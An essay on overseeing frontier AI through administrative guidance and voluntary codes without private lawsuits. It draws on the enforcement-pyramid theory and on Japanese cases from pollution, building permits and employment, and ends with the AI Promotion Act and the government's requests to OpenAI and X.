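# Administrative guidance and voluntary oversight of frontier AI without private lawsuits

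## How guidance, public enforcement and private lawsuits work

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and laws often identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. Governments worried about these models can ask developers to act, order them to act, or pass laws that let injured people sue. Much of the oversight so far has relied on requests. Ministries publish guidelines, companies sign pledges, and government testers examine models with the developers' permission. The question of whether this approach can work without a right to sue predates AI. Inspectors of coal mines and nursing homes faced a version of it decades ago, and much of the theory comes from observing them.

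A hypothetical case helps distinguish guidance, public enforcement and private lawsuits. Suppose a ministry learns from a security researcher that a foreign company's newly released model writes working code for breaking into hospital networks. The ministry wants the company to block such requests and share its own test results. Some weeks later, a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital, harming patients.

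### Requests and mediation

The ministry may already have soft law, meaning guidelines, codes, pledges and requests that set expectations but that nobody can enforce directly in court. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, adopt a test from Abbott and Snidal, who look at how precise a rule is, whether it creates a legal obligation, and whether it gives a third party authority to interpret and apply it. An instrument that is weak on any one of these counts as soft law, so even a statute can qualify. Japan's 2025 AI law looks like an example, since the law firm Baker McKenzie describes it as encouraging businesses to cooperate without penalising those that do not.

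A guideline on cyber misuse helps the hospital only if somebody invokes it, usually through administrative guidance (*gyosei shido* in Japanese). This is a request or advice from a government body asking a company to do something or refrain from it, which the company may lawfully refuse. Under Japan's *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993, in the government's English version on Japanese Law Translation), guidance depends solely on voluntary cooperation, and officials must not treat a company worse because it declined. They must state the purpose, the content and who is responsible, and put an oral request in writing if the company asks, with some exceptions.

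An official asks the developer to block the dangerous requests. The official knows only what the researcher reported and what the company chooses to hand over. An AI safety institute (a government body that tests models and advises on their risks, usually without power to give orders) could check the public version itself, but would need the company's consent to see unreleased versions or internal records. Formally, the company risks nothing by refusing, and the hospital receives nothing whether or not the company agrees. The Japanese Act's chapter on guidance does not apply to guidance that officials issue directly to collect information for their duties, so its ban on retaliation would cover the request to block attacks but not the request for test results.

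After the attack the ministry might try informal mediation, in which an official or panel helps the two sides settle but cannot impose a result. Each side brings the facts it is willing to share. The hospital gets money if the company agrees to pay, and the company's main risk in walking away is whatever the hospital or the ministry can do next. Mediation is attractive because it is cheap. *Private Enforcement of Statutory and Administrative Law in the United States* (Burbank, Farhang and Kritzer, 2011) cites an English scholar's observation that people who use tribunals and ombudsmen, two other alternatives to the courts, typically pay little or nothing at the start and may not need a lawyer.

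### Orders and lawsuits

Public enforcement means investigation, orders and fines by a regulator, ministry or attorney general, and it requires a statute. With one, the ministry can demand the test results, order changes to the model and fine the company for refusing. Issuing such an order takes more work than sending a letter, because a Japanese agency must generally first tell the company the legal basis and the facts, and hear its side. Fines normally go to the state, so the hospital gets no compensation unless the statute provides for it. The hospital also cannot make the ministry act. The Administrative Procedure Act allows anyone to ask an agency to act, but only to correct a breach of law. The agency must then investigate, but it decides whether action is necessary.

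A hospital that wants to act for itself has to go to court. A private right of action is a statutory right for a private person to sue over a breach of the statute. The legislature has to decide at least who may sue and for what remedy, according to *Private Rights of Action in US Privacy Legislation*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If a statute doesn't say whether private persons may sue, American federal courts usually find that they may not. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that judges may not create such a right where Congress did not intend one, however desirable it might be as policy (Stephenson, *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, 2005).

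A tort claim is a lawsuit for compensation under general law, such as negligence or product liability, and needs no AI statute. The hospital would have to persuade a court that the developer, and not only the criminal, was responsible for the harm. It would start out knowing little about what happened inside the company, though the court might order the company to produce documents. A developer that refuses to settle risks a judgment for damages, and here the money goes to the people who suffered. An AI law with no private right of action may leave tort claims unaffected, so a country with such a law does not necessarily regulate AI "without lawsuits".

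Some arrangements combine these routes. Under a comply-or-explain rule, a company either follows a code or states publicly why it does not. A safe harbour protects a company that meets a stated standard from legal liability. This gives companies a reason to meet a voluntary standard, but only where they could otherwise be held liable.

### Why a company obeys a request it can refuse

Companies comply with requests more often than their legal position would suggest. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite tried to explain why, using Braithwaite's interviews and observation in drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes. They report that executives whose corporations had been through public scandals cared deeply about reputation for its own sake, although serious damage to profits was not widespread. Some managers did costly things out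 of duty. Nursing homes in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone still agreed to expensive changes because an inspector told them that the law, or the residents' interest, required it. Some of this evidence is what executives told a researcher about themselves, and Ayres and Braithwaite concede that talk of responsibility quite often came with no responsible action.

A company may also follow voluntary guidance because it needs a permit, a subsidy or a government contract. The Japanese Act bars officials who cannot use a licensing power, or do not intend to, from forcing compliance by hinting that they could use it. Officials who do mention such a power must cite the provision and explain why it applies. Subsidies can turn a guideline into a requirement even without a hint from officials. Baker McKenzie gives the example of the Japanese agriculture ministry's guidelines on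 contracts for AI and data. When farmers use subsidies to adopt smart equipment, compliance with those guidelines becomes a formal requirement of the service contract.

Companies also expect to deal with the same officials again. An executive who would rather get out of a bargain may keep it because doing so improves the company's position in the next negotiation. According to Ayres and Braithwaite, firms often dismiss employees who damage relations with a regulator.

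Firms may also comply because of regulatory threat, the prospect that refusing a voluntary request will bring a binding rule or sanction. Industry associations sometimes press members to cooperate for this reason, since one firm's refusal can lead to stricter rules for all of them. Economists have modelled this bargain formally. In the invented case, the developer may want to sell software to the same government, and it will certainly hear from the ministry about its next model. If it also expects parliament to legislate after a refusal, the request is much less voluntary than the letter's wording suggests.

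### The enforcement pyramid

The enforcement pyramid is meant to deal with these conflicting motives. If a regulator treats a well-meaning firm as a criminal, the firm's staff stop cooperating, but if it relies on persuasion alone, a firm that thinks only about money will take advantage. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that regulators start with persuasion and escalate only if the firm does not respond. In their example, the next steps are a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, temporary loss of the licence and finally permanent loss. Most cases should end at the persuasion stage, and the regulator should forgive a firm that returns to compliance. This strategy is known as tit for tat, and the political scientist John Scholz had already used game theory to apply it to regulation.

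The intermediate steps matter as much as the top one. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air can hardly ever use it, because neither politicians nor the public would accept that penalty for an ordinary offence. The station knows this, so the threat does little to deter it. Rising penalties also discourage delay. Without them, a firm benefits from continuing to negotiate, because talks postpone the cost of complying and may end in a cheaper deal.

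Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries, which is closer to the position of AI developers who have signed pledges. At the bottom is self-regulation. At the next level, each firm writes its own rules, which the state ratifies and enforces if the firm fails to. Above that, the state imposes the rules and has discretion over punishment, and at the top the punishment is automatic. Their argument implies that self-regulation becomes less likely to work if the upper levels are removed, which is a problem for anyone who likes voluntary schemes because they are gentle.

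In a classification of 96 Australian agencies, one group had enormous powers, such as closing an insurer or halting an oil rig, but hardly ever used them. That pattern fits the theory, but it would fit equally well if the agencies were too close to their industries to act. The classification recorded how agencies enforced the law, not how well firms obeyed it.

Neither pyramid requires a private lawsuit, and the state imposes every sanction in the examples. But in a later summary, *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite insists that regulators will be captured, meaning that they will come to serve the firms they oversee, unless a third party takes part in dealings between the state and business. He and Ayres mainly had trade unions and public interest groups in mind, but injured people with a right to sue could also be a third party.

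### What lawsuits add, and what they cost

Unlike most countries, the United States relies mainly on private plaintiffs to enforce its most important statutes, according to ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. Their first advantage is that they can sue when officials do nothing. Agencies run short of money and staff, and some give in to political pressure or to lobbying by the firms they oversee. Stephenson adds that a private suit may shame the agency into acting.

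The second addition is compensation, and the third is compelled disclosure, which American lawyers call discovery. Each side can make the other hand over documents before trial. In the invented case, this might be the only way for the hospital to learn whether the developer's own tests had predicted the attack. The benefit depends heavily on the country, and Burbank and colleagues doubt that English discovery has ever been as broad as American discovery. Information disclosed to a plaintiff may also stay hidden from the public. AARP's *Private Enforcement of Legal Rights*, a policy statement from the American lobby for older people, cites Purdue Pharma, which kept information about the dangers of its painkiller OxyContin hidden through more than a dozen lawsuit settlements.

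Critics of lawsuits complain most often about expense. Burbank and colleagues review forty years of research on discovery, which found disproportionate costs in only a small share of cases. Those cases are complex and have high stakes, as a suit over a frontier model very likely would. Plaintiffs may also bring weak claims to extract a settlement, and voters can't hold them accountable for the priorities they set.

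Private lawsuits can discourage firms from cooperating with officials, and this is the drawback that matters most for voluntary oversight. A firm that helps officials write a detailed standard may later be sued for breaching it. Stephenson gives the example of American nursing homes that helped generate rules for their industry, after which plaintiffs based fraud claims on breaches of those rules. An AI company with good lawyers would consider this risk before signing a safety code. But Stephenson also states that cooperation does not work without a credible threat of coercion. Both lawsuits and public sanctions can provide that threat, so a government that rules out private lawsuits relies more on public sanctions.

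### What is particular to frontier AI

Most of this theory was developed for industries with many firms. One standard argument for private suits is that officials cannot monitor every firm, but this argument is weaker for frontier AI because only a few companies build frontier models, and a ministry can contact all of them in an afternoon. By contrast, Burbank and colleagues estimate that only about one per cent of the private employers covered by the main American law on job discrimination were sued under it in 2004, so the law had to work mostly through suits against a few employers that deterred the rest.

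Getting the leading AI developers to do anything is harder, because for most governments they are foreign companies. Most governments also do not license AI models, so they have no permit to withhold, and blocking a popular model would resemble taking a television station off the air. Erdélyi and Goldsmith argue that purely national rules fit AI badly because its effects reach beyond the territory a government controls. Braithwaite addressed a similar problem in poor countries, which struggled to escalate enforcement against powerful corporations. He redrew the enforcement pyramid so that they could escalate through networks of other actors. A rich country with no frontier developer of its own may be in much the same position.

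Regulators in complex fields generally lack expertise and resources, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith think that AI makes both shortages worse. Private plaintiffs are supposed to help, because the people a violation hurts often detect it before officials do. That advantage looks smaller with frontier models. A hospital can tell that somebody attacked it, but it may never find out which model helped, and it cannot see the tests the developer ran before release.

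Finally, the harm could be too great for a court to repair. A company can pay damages only up to what it owns, and no payment undoes a mass-casualty attack. Much of the value of oversight therefore comes before anyone is injured, when there may be no plaintiff and the authority may be able to do no more than send a letter.

Four questions help explain how a particular arrangement works: what the authority could do, under the law and in practice; what the companies did, as distinct from what they promised; who, if anyone, could compel them; and what changed the arrangement, if it changed. Knowing whether the arrangement is called voluntary or binding answers very little of this.

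## Japan before AI: pollution victims, equal employment and the limits of guidance

Japanese officials relied on guidance and mediation long before anyone asked them to oversee AI, in disputes over matters as different as apartment blocks and mercury poisoning. Some of these disputes also reached the courts, so we can compare what people got with and without a lawsuit. Developers sued the authorities in the building cases that set the legal limits of guidance. In the pollution and employment cases, injured people and employees sued companies, often after mediation had given them little.

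### An apartment block in Shinagawa

Shiono (1982), in *Administrative Guidance in Japan (Gyosei-Shido)*, introduced the subject to foreign readers with the example of a building permit. An agency approves plans that meet the Building Standards Law, but the building can still cause conflict, and officials who want the developer to change it can only request the change.

In the Shinagawa case, a developer applied to officials in Tokyo in October 1972 to build an apartment block with nine storeys above ground. The law gave the building official 21 days to answer. Neighbours objected that the block would take their sunlight and create strong winds, and in December city officials asked the developer to settle with them. By 26 December the building official had checked the plans and found them lawful, but he withheld approval while the talks continued. The developer met the neighbours more than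 ten times.

In February 1973 Tokyo announced new height limits that would take effect on 19 April. It asked developers who had already applied to redesign their buildings to meet the limits, and decided not to approve any building until its developer had settled with the neighbours. If the talks continued past April, the developer would have to redesign at great cost. On 1 March it filed a complaint with Tokyo's building review board, demanding a decision. It also kept negotiating, and on 30 March it agreed to pay the neighbours compensation. Tokyo approved the building three days later. The developer then sued Tokyo for the extra construction costs and interest.

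The Supreme Court ruled in July 1985 that Tokyo was liable for the delay from 1 March onwards. In the judgment, which the Courts of Japan publish in full, the court held that officials must approve lawful plans promptly because they have essentially no discretion. But where a building would considerably harm its neighbours, officials could wait for a reasonable time while the developer cooperated voluntarily. A developer that agreed to talk to the neighbours had not automatically agreed to the delay. Once it sincerely and clearly refused to cooperate any further while its application was undecided, officials had to decide, unless the refusal would offend society's sense of justice when weighed against the public interest.

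The developer's earlier conduct helped its case. The court noted that the developer had cooperated actively, that it was not solely to blame for the failed talks, and that officials had asked for the redesign more than three months after the application. A company that refused to talk at all might do worse under this test, though how much worse is unclear. Legal scholars still disagree about whether the developer's stated refusal or the surrounding circumstances mattered more.

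Yamamoto (山本), in *行政指導の違法性に関する一考察*, a study of when guidance becomes unlawful, thinks the court gave officials too much discretion. In his view, the law required approval as soon as the plans passed, and a request to the developer could not make an unlawful delay lawful. If Tokyo needed the power to delay approval, he argues, it should have asked parliament for it. This is a reasonable reading of the statute, but it would have left the neighbours with very little leverage. They won their compensation while Tokyo was withholding the permit, during the month of delay that the court found unlawful.

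Local governments continued to use administrative guidance. In Yamanashi Prefecture, guidelines asked anyone planning a building of 13 metres or more to consult the local mayor and obtain the governor's approval before applying for a permit. A company applied in March 1991 and received neither an approval nor a rejection. A lower court declared the failure to decide unlawful, in a judgment available on the Courts of Japan website.

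### The water supply in Musashino

Musashino, a city in western Tokyo, went further than withholding a permit. Apartment blocks had multiplied there from about 1969, and the city was short of schools and nurseries. In October 1971 it adopted guidelines for large housing developments and for buildings of 10 metres or more. No statute authorised them. They required developers to consult the mayor, obtain the consent of affected neighbours, hand over roads free of charge and contribute to the cost of schools. For a plan of 15 to 113 homes, the school contribution was 544,000 yen per home. The city warned in the guidelines that it might refuse water and sewerage to a developer that did not comply.

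Compliance was almost complete. According to Yamamoto, the court found that developers who could not follow the guidelines in practice gave up their projects, and that the city never reduced or deferred a school contribution. The one exception was a local construction company that started an apartment block in 1975 without the city's approval. When the city refused to install a water meter, the company went to court and won an order requiring the city to supply water. Twelve days later the two sides settled, and the company agreed to pay the neighbours 3.5 million yen and to "donate" the school contribution after all.

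In 1977 the same company built again without following the guidelines. The city again refused water, this time also to the people who moved in. Prosecutors charged the mayor with breaking the Water Supply Act, which forbids a supplier to refuse a customer without a legitimate reason. His lawyers argued that he had never finally rejected the applications and had only held them back so that guidance could continue. The appeal court dismissed the appeal, in a judgment available from the Courts of Japan, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in 1989. Residents also sued him over 1.5 million yen of city money spent on his defence lawyers, and a further judgment from the Courts of Japan ordered him to repay it.

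Another developer paid, which was the more usual course. He planned a three-storey block of rented flats in 1977, and his school contribution was 15,232,000 yen. He asked twice for a reduction or more time, but officials refused because there was no precedent. His architect's firm warned him that the city would cut off his water if he did not pay. He paid in November 1977 and later sued to get the money back. Two courts rejected his claim, the second because he seemed to have more or less accepted the payment at the time.

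The Supreme Court reversed that decision on state liability in February 1993. It accepted that a city may ask for donations as long as it does not impair the developer's freedom to refuse. But Musashino had backed its request with a sanction that the law did not allow and that would have made the building unusable. The court considered this compulsion, even though the guidelines had a good purpose and many residents supported them. The case went back to the lower court, where the city settled by paying him the amount of the contribution, more than fifteen years after he had paid it.

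The developer in this case had never clearly refused, so the Shinagawa test alone would not have helped him much. One explanation, which Yamamoto reports from the scholar Nakagawa, is that courts give officials more leeway when they mediate between private parties than when they ask a company to cover public costs. Yamamoto argues that the developer was always free to refuse, and should have done so and then sued if the city retaliated. But Yamamoto underrates the pressure to comply, since the construction company that went to court in 1975 won and still ended up paying.

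Musashino eventually turned its requests into law. The city's *開発等事業者向けガイド* (2017), a guide for developers, explains that a 2009 ordinance took over the purpose of the 1971 guidelines. The ordinance restricts when construction may start and includes provisions on violators.

### The rules of 1993

Parliament passed the Administrative Procedure Act later in 1993. Besides the general ban on retaliation, the act has a rule for situations like the one in Shinagawa. Under Article 33, if officials ask an applicant to withdraw or change an application and the applicant makes clear that it will not comply, they must not obstruct the applicant's rights by continuing to press. The English text on Japanese Law Translation contains no exception for refusals that offend society's sense of justice, so on paper the article protects companies more firmly than the 1985 judgment did.

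Under Article 36, an agency that wants the same thing from several companies must generally draw up guidelines and publish them in advance, which makes it harder for a ministry to settle an industry's practices in private. Under Article 36-2, a company that receives guidance to correct a breach of law can ask the agency to stop if the guidance does not meet the conditions in the statute it is based on. The agency must then investigate. This procedure does not cover requests that have no basis in a statute.

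These protections have gaps. Yamamoto writes that Musashino's refusal to supply water would clearly violate the ban on retaliation today, but the Act exempts guidance by local governments and requires them only to try to take equivalent measures. A city is therefore bound by its own rules and by the Supreme Court's judgments. The exemption does not cover a national ministry that sends requests to AI developers. The Act's chapter on guidance also sets no penalty for officials who ignore its rules. A company that loses money because of guidance can claim compensation under the State Redress Act, which courts and most scholars apply to guidance, though Yamamoto would prefer such claims to be made under the Civil Code.

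Most of these rules protect the company that receives a request. They do little for someone whom the company has injured.

### "Sympathy money" at Minamata

The chemical company Chisso discharged mercury compounds into the sea at Minamata, a town on the island of Kyushu. People who ate the local fish suffered severe brain and nerve damage, and doctors reported the outbreak in May 1956. By the summer of 1959, researchers at Kumamoto University suspected organic mercury, but Chisso disputed their findings. That October, the director of Chisso's factory hospital, Hajime Hosokawa, saw the same symptoms in a cat he had fed the plant's waste water, and the company did not disclose the result.

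The patients' families demanded compensation, and the two sides signed an agreement on 30 December 1959 after mediation by a committee that included the governor of Kumamoto Prefecture. Chisso promised 300,000 yen for each death and 100,000 yen a year for each adult patient, and called the payments "sympathy money" (*mimaikin*) to avoid admitting fault. In return, the families gave up all further claims, even if the factory later proved to be the cause of the disease.

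The agreement did bring poor families some money within weeks of their protests, whereas a lawsuit would have taken years and might have failed. But the mediators could not make Chisso reveal the results of its experiments, and the families signed without knowing about them. The agreement also did not stop the pollution, and Chisso kept using the process that produced the mercury until 1968. In 1965 doctors found the same disease in Niigata, on the other side of the country, downstream from a Showa Denko factory.

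The Niigata victims sued in 1967, and victims of three other pollution disasters followed. All four groups won, relying on general liability law or, in the cadmium case, on mining law.

| Case | Suit filed | Defendant | First judgment for the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itai-itai disease, cadmium poisoning in Toyama | March 1968 | Mitsui Mining and Smelting | June 1971 |
| Minamata disease in Niigata | June 1967 | Showa Denko | September 1971 |
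| Asthma in Yokkaichi | September 1967 | Six companies at an industrial complex | July 1972 |
| Minamata disease in Kumamoto | June 1969 | Chisso | March 1973 |

The victims' main obstacle was proving causation, because they could not see inside the factories. The courts made this easier. In the Niigata case, once the victims had traced the poison to the factory gate, the company had to show that it was not the source. The Toyama and Yokkaichi courts accepted statistical evidence from whole populations, and the Yokkaichi court held the six companies jointly liable although nobody could tell whose smoke had made which person ill.

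At Minamata, the national government formally named Chisso's waste as the cause in September 1968. The families then split. One group left the matter to a committee appointed by the Ministry of Health and Welfare and in 1970 accepted its terms, which gave at most about 4 million yen for a death. The other group sued. Hosokawa, by then dying of cancer, testified from his hospital bed about the cat experiment, so the lawsuit put on record evidence that the mediators of 1959 had never seen.

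The Kumamoto District Court ruled for the second group on 20 March 1973. Chisso relied on the 1959 agreement, in which families had given up their claims. The court found that Chisso had exploited the families' poverty and ignorance to obtain this waiver for very small sums. It therefore held the agreement void under Article 90 of the Civil Code, which invalidates contracts contrary to public order and good morals. The court awarded up to 18 million yen per victim, sixty times the death payment of 1959. Inflation explains little of the difference, since consumer prices had only slightly more than doubled. In July Chisso agreed to pay comparable sums to other patients whom the authorities had certified, including those who had not sued.

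The two groups chose their own routes, so they may have differed in ways that affected their compensation. The families who sued may have had stronger claims or more outside support, and by 1973 three earlier judgments against other companies were influencing Chisso's negotiations. But a gap between 4 million and 18 million yen, for the same disease in the same town, is hard to attribute to these differences alone.

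### Compensation without a trial

Parliament acted while the suits were still going on. The Pollution Dispute Settlement Act of 1970 created a national commission and prefectural panels to mediate, conciliate and arbitrate disputes, and a special session that year passed or amended fourteen pollution laws. A 1972 amendment to the Act allowed the national commission to rule on liability and causation. The lawsuits, public protest and local elections all contributed to these changes, and no one can cleanly separate their effects.

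The Pollution-Related Health Damage Compensation Act followed in October 1973. It let people with certain respiratory diseases in designated areas claim benefits without proving which factory had made them ill. A charge on companies' sulphur emissions funded most of those benefits. For Minamata disease and other illnesses with a specific cause, officials had to certify each patient. Companies paid far more under this scheme than they had under the mediated agreements, but they also gained some predictability, since the Yokkaichi judgment had exposed many other factories to similar suits.

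The scheme did not end the litigation at Minamata, because officials rejected many applications. Patients who had moved to the Osaka area sued the state and Kumamoto Prefecture, and in October 2004 the Supreme Court held both liable for failing to restrict Chisso's discharges from January 1960 onwards. The authorities could therefore have used their powers around the time the families signed the sympathy-money agreement. Mediation had dealt with the complaints of people who were already ill, while the factory continued to poison others.

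### A duty to endeavour

In employment, by contrast, women were winning in court before parliament created a mediation scheme. In 1966 the Tokyo District Court ruled against Sumitomo Cement, which required women to resign when they married. In 1981 the Supreme Court struck down a rule at Nissan that made women retire five years earlier than men. The courts used Article 90 of the Civil Code in these cases too. Such suits succeeded mainly against rules on retirement and dismissal, and did much less for women whom employers had never hired or promoted.

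The Equal Employment Opportunity Law of 1985, which took effect in April 1986, required employers to make efforts to treat women equally in recruitment, hiring, assignment and promotion, an obligation lawyers call a duty to endeavour. The law prohibited discrimination outright only in some training, some benefits, retirement and dismissal. It contained no fines for discrimination and no private right of action, although women could still sue under the Civil Code and other general law.

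For disputes, the law offered mediation by a commission in each prefecture. After an employee applied, mediation could start only if the head of the local labour ministry office judged it necessary and the employer then consented. Commissions opened only one mediation under these rules before the 1997 reform. It began in 1994 with the consent of the employer, Sumitomo Metal Industries. The women who had applied found the mediation proposal inadequate and sued. Officials turned down a similar request from women at Sumitomo Electric, saying that the company had hired the men they compared themselves with under a different category. Those women also sued, and settled with the company and the state on appeal at the end of 2003.

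One mediation in more than a decade is a very poor result for a national scheme, particularly when the ministry was receiving many enquiries from working women. The law did have other effects. After 1986, many large firms replaced openly separate recruitment for men and women with a "career" track and a "general" track. But employers put almost all women on the general track, so part of the change was in name only.

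The 1997 amendment, in force from April 1999, turned the duty to endeavour into a prohibition. Either side could now start mediation without the other's consent, and the ministry could publish the name of an employer that ignored a formal recommendation. The 2006 amendment, in force from April 2007, extended protection to men, banned some forms of indirect discrimination and added a small fine for employers that failed to report to the ministry or reported falsely. Mediators still could not impose a result. The ministry first published an employer's name in 2015, in the case of a clinic that had dismissed a pregnant employee.

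### Why officials preferred informality

In *Law and Social Change in Postwar Japan* (1987), which covers both pollution and employment, the legal scholar Frank Upham argued that Japanese officials wanted to control the pace and direction of social change more than to prevent it. Lawsuits threatened that control because victims could use them to set the agenda, produce general rules and attract public sympathy. The government therefore responded to successful suits by making concessions and moving later disputes into procedures that officials managed. On this reading, the pollution statutes and the equal employment law both fit this pattern, although the pollution statutes gave victims much more.

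John Haley, another American scholar of Japanese law, based his account on the weakness of the state. In a 1978 article, he attributed Japanese avoidance of court to the shortage of judges and lawyers and the limited remedies that courts could offer, rather than to a dislike of conflict. His book *Authority without Power* (1991) extended the argument to ministries, which had wide authority but few means of coercion. They therefore had to negotiate with companies, which could extract concessions in return for compliance.

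Michael Young gave consensus a larger role. His 1984 *Columbia Law Review* article, *Judicial Review of Administrative Guidance*, examined lower-court cases similar to Shinagawa, which the Supreme Court decided a year later. In his view, judges encouraged negotiated settlements by letting officials bring a developer into negotiations and keep it there for a while, but intervened when pressure replaced bargaining. The Supreme Court's Shinagawa judgment fits this description well.

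Young's account explains Shinagawa, where the neighbours had a real interest at stake and obtained a settlement. It does not explain Minamata, where one side knew much more than the other and there was hardly a fair bargain for a court to encourage. Haley's account fits Musashino well, because the city had no legal power to charge developers for schools and used the water supply as leverage instead. It fits Chisso less well, since the Supreme Court later found that the authorities had the power to restrict the company's discharges.

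Upham's and Haley's accounts also imply different results from reform. If ministries rely on requests because they lack power, they should rely on them less once parliament gives them sanctions. If they prefer requests because these preserve their discretion, they may rarely use new sanctions. The labour ministry's record after 1999 is closer to the second prediction, since it had the power to name employers for sixteen years before using it. But the power may have been effective even while unused, if employers complied to avoid being named.

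## Japan's AI Promotion Act: from requests to proposed penalties

Japan's first AI law, the AI Promotion Act, authorised officials to make requests but not to enforce them. Parliament passed it on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. Less than fifteen months later, a government panel outlined a bill to add orders and penalties. By comparison, parliament took twelve years to turn the employers' duty to endeavour into a prohibition.

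### What the Act lets officials do

Most of the Act is about promoting AI, and it contains no penalties. It creates a strategy headquarters, made up of all cabinet ministers and led by the prime minister, and requires a national AI plan. The Cabinet Office's briefing on the bill, written in January 2025 for the government's legal reviewers, lists responsibilities for the state, local governments, research bodies, businesses and the general public. One Asia Lawyers Group (2026) writes in *グローバルビジネスと人権*, a newsletter on business and human rights, that only Article 7 of the Act's 28 articles really addresses companies.

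Article 7 requires businesses that develop or provide AI products, or use AI in their own work, to cooperate with national and local government policies. This duty is stronger than the duty to endeavour in the 1985 employment law, but nothing happens to a company that refuses, and no regulator decides what cooperation requires. Under the same article, companies should also try to use AI actively and become more efficient, which suggests that promoting AI use is one of the law's priorities.

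Under Article 16, officials may collect information on how people develop and use AI, and analyse cases in which someone has infringed people's rights or interests by using AI for an improper purpose or in an improper way. They may then give companies guidance, advice and information, and take "other necessary measures". Officials could not use that last phrase to order a company to change a model, because a Japanese agency generally needs a specific statutory basis to impose an obligation. They could probably use the article to publish the name of a company that had behaved badly, as the labour ministry can with employers.

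In the hypothetical hospital case, the ministry could investigate the attack and ask the developer for its test results. The developer would have a statutory duty to cooperate but could ignore the request without penalty.

### Why the experts preferred cooperation

The Act followed the advice of a government expert panel, which settled its main points in December 2024 and finalised its interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), on 4 February 2025. According to Jiji Press's *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024), the panel wanted the government to both encourage innovation and deal with risks, and warned that excessive regulation could hold the technology back. It recommended legal regulation only where the government could not expect companies to act voluntarily.

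Japan was also behind in using generative AI. In a survey for the communications ministry's 2024 white paper, about 9 per cent of people in Japan had used it, compared with 46 per cent in the United States. Being behind gave the government reason to worry more about discouraging companies than about supervising them too little.

The panel saw a problem with relying entirely on goodwill. It wanted the government to investigate the causes of serious incidents, and it thought officials would need legal authority to request information from companies in Japan and abroad. Parliament responded by creating a duty to cooperate, with no penalty for refusing. That duty could help when companies were willing to share records but wanted a legal reason to do so, perhaps because their lawyers were cautious, but it gave officials no way to compel a company that did not want to answer.

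The panel's advice also gave later governments a test for when to regulate, which was whether voluntary action could be expected. Under that test, each refusal by a company strengthens the case for regulation. Officials did not present this as a threat, but a developer that followed Japanese policy closely could have read it as one.

### Guidelines, a code and a testing institute

Ministries set out most of what they expect of companies in documents outside the Act. The economy and communications ministries first published their AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, before the Act existed, and issued version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. The guidelines are for developers, providers and business users, and cover topics such as safety, privacy, security and transparency. In December 2025, the strategy headquarters adopted a separate guideline on appropriate development and use under Article 13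 of the Act. One Asia Lawyers Group warns companies not to assume that they need do nothing because there are no binding rules. The law firm has an interest in giving that advice, but Japanese business customers and subsidy programmes can turn such guidelines into contract terms.

The communications ministry planned a more direct incentive, resembling a safe harbour, that would make it easier for companies to obtain legal protection if they adopt its security measures. マイナビニュース's news report *【総務省】AIの安全性確保へ指針案 事業者に情報漏えい対策要請* (2026) describes this plan and the draft guideline on the measures, which an expert panel completed in December 2025. The guideline covers attempts to overload AI systems and prompt injection, in which an attacker writes instructions that make a model leak data or malfunction. The panel asked developers to train their models to recognise malicious instructions and to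 check answers for confidential information, though it conceded that nobody could remove the risk entirely.

For training data, the government chose a comply-or-explain code. On 18 August 2026 another expert panel broadly approved the plan, in which the government asks generative AI companies to disclose the data they train on and how they collect it. The headline of Jiji Press's *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data* is misleading, since the article describes the code as non-binding. A company that neither complies nor explains breaks no law. Authors and artists might still benefit, because they could use a published refusal to decide which companies to question. But they could not check a disclosure against the company's records.

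Japan's AI Safety Institute is similarly limited because it has no power to make a developer hand over an unreleased model. It opened in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, and publishes guides on evaluating models and on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The institute does have a voice in policy, since its head sits on the government's expert panel on AI strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes of November 2025.

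### The request to OpenAI

Officials had an early chance to try the new arrangements when OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes short videos from written descriptions, on 30 September 2025, a month after the Act came fully into force. Users soon made clips of famous anime characters. OpenAI initially left it to rights holders to object if they did not want their characters to appear.

The Cabinet Office asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible for intellectual property and AI, disclosed the request on 10 October. The digital minister, Masaaki Taira, hoped OpenAI would comply voluntarily and suggested the government could use the new Act if it did not. This was a weak regulatory threat, because the Act would only have allowed officials to investigate and then ask again.

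OpenAI did change its policy. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the change on 3 October, a week before the minister's announcement. He said rights holders would get more control over the use of their characters, in a system closer to asking permission first. American studios and talent agencies were also complaining at the time. The Japanese request may have influenced how OpenAI carried out the change, but it is hard to credit the request with the change itself.

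Japanese rights holders were still dissatisfied at the end of October, when seventeen publishers, including Kodansha and Shogakukan, denounced the app and alleged that OpenAI had trained it on their works illegally. They also warned of legal action, according to CoinGeek's *Japan weighs strict AI rules as copyright fears mount*. Because copyright law lets owners sue, OpenAI had to consider what Japanese or American courts might decide as well as what the Cabinet Office wanted.

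### The request to X

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to alter photographs of real women and children to make them appear undressed or nearly undressed. The Cabinet Office asked X to curb the images and sent it written questions. On 16 January, the minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, said that X had not replied and that the government would consider every option if matters did not improve.

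X had already changed Grok by then. It first limited some image generation to paying users, and a day or two before the minister spoke it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Officials elsewhere had gone further than writing letters. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British communications regulator and California's attorney general had opened investigations. X made its changes without answering Japan's questions, which suggests that the pressure came mainly from other countries. Japan benefited from foreign enforcement because X made at least part of the change worldwide.

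The two requests had different purposes. The Cabinet Office wanted both companies to change their products, and each did so to some extent, under pressure from several directions. It also wanted information from X, which no foreign regulator would obtain for Japan. Changing a product satisfies everyone who complained about it, whereas answering one government's questions benefits only that government, and the answers could later be used against the company. Guidance is therefore likely to be less effective at obtaining information than at securing visible changes, though this inference rests on only two cases.

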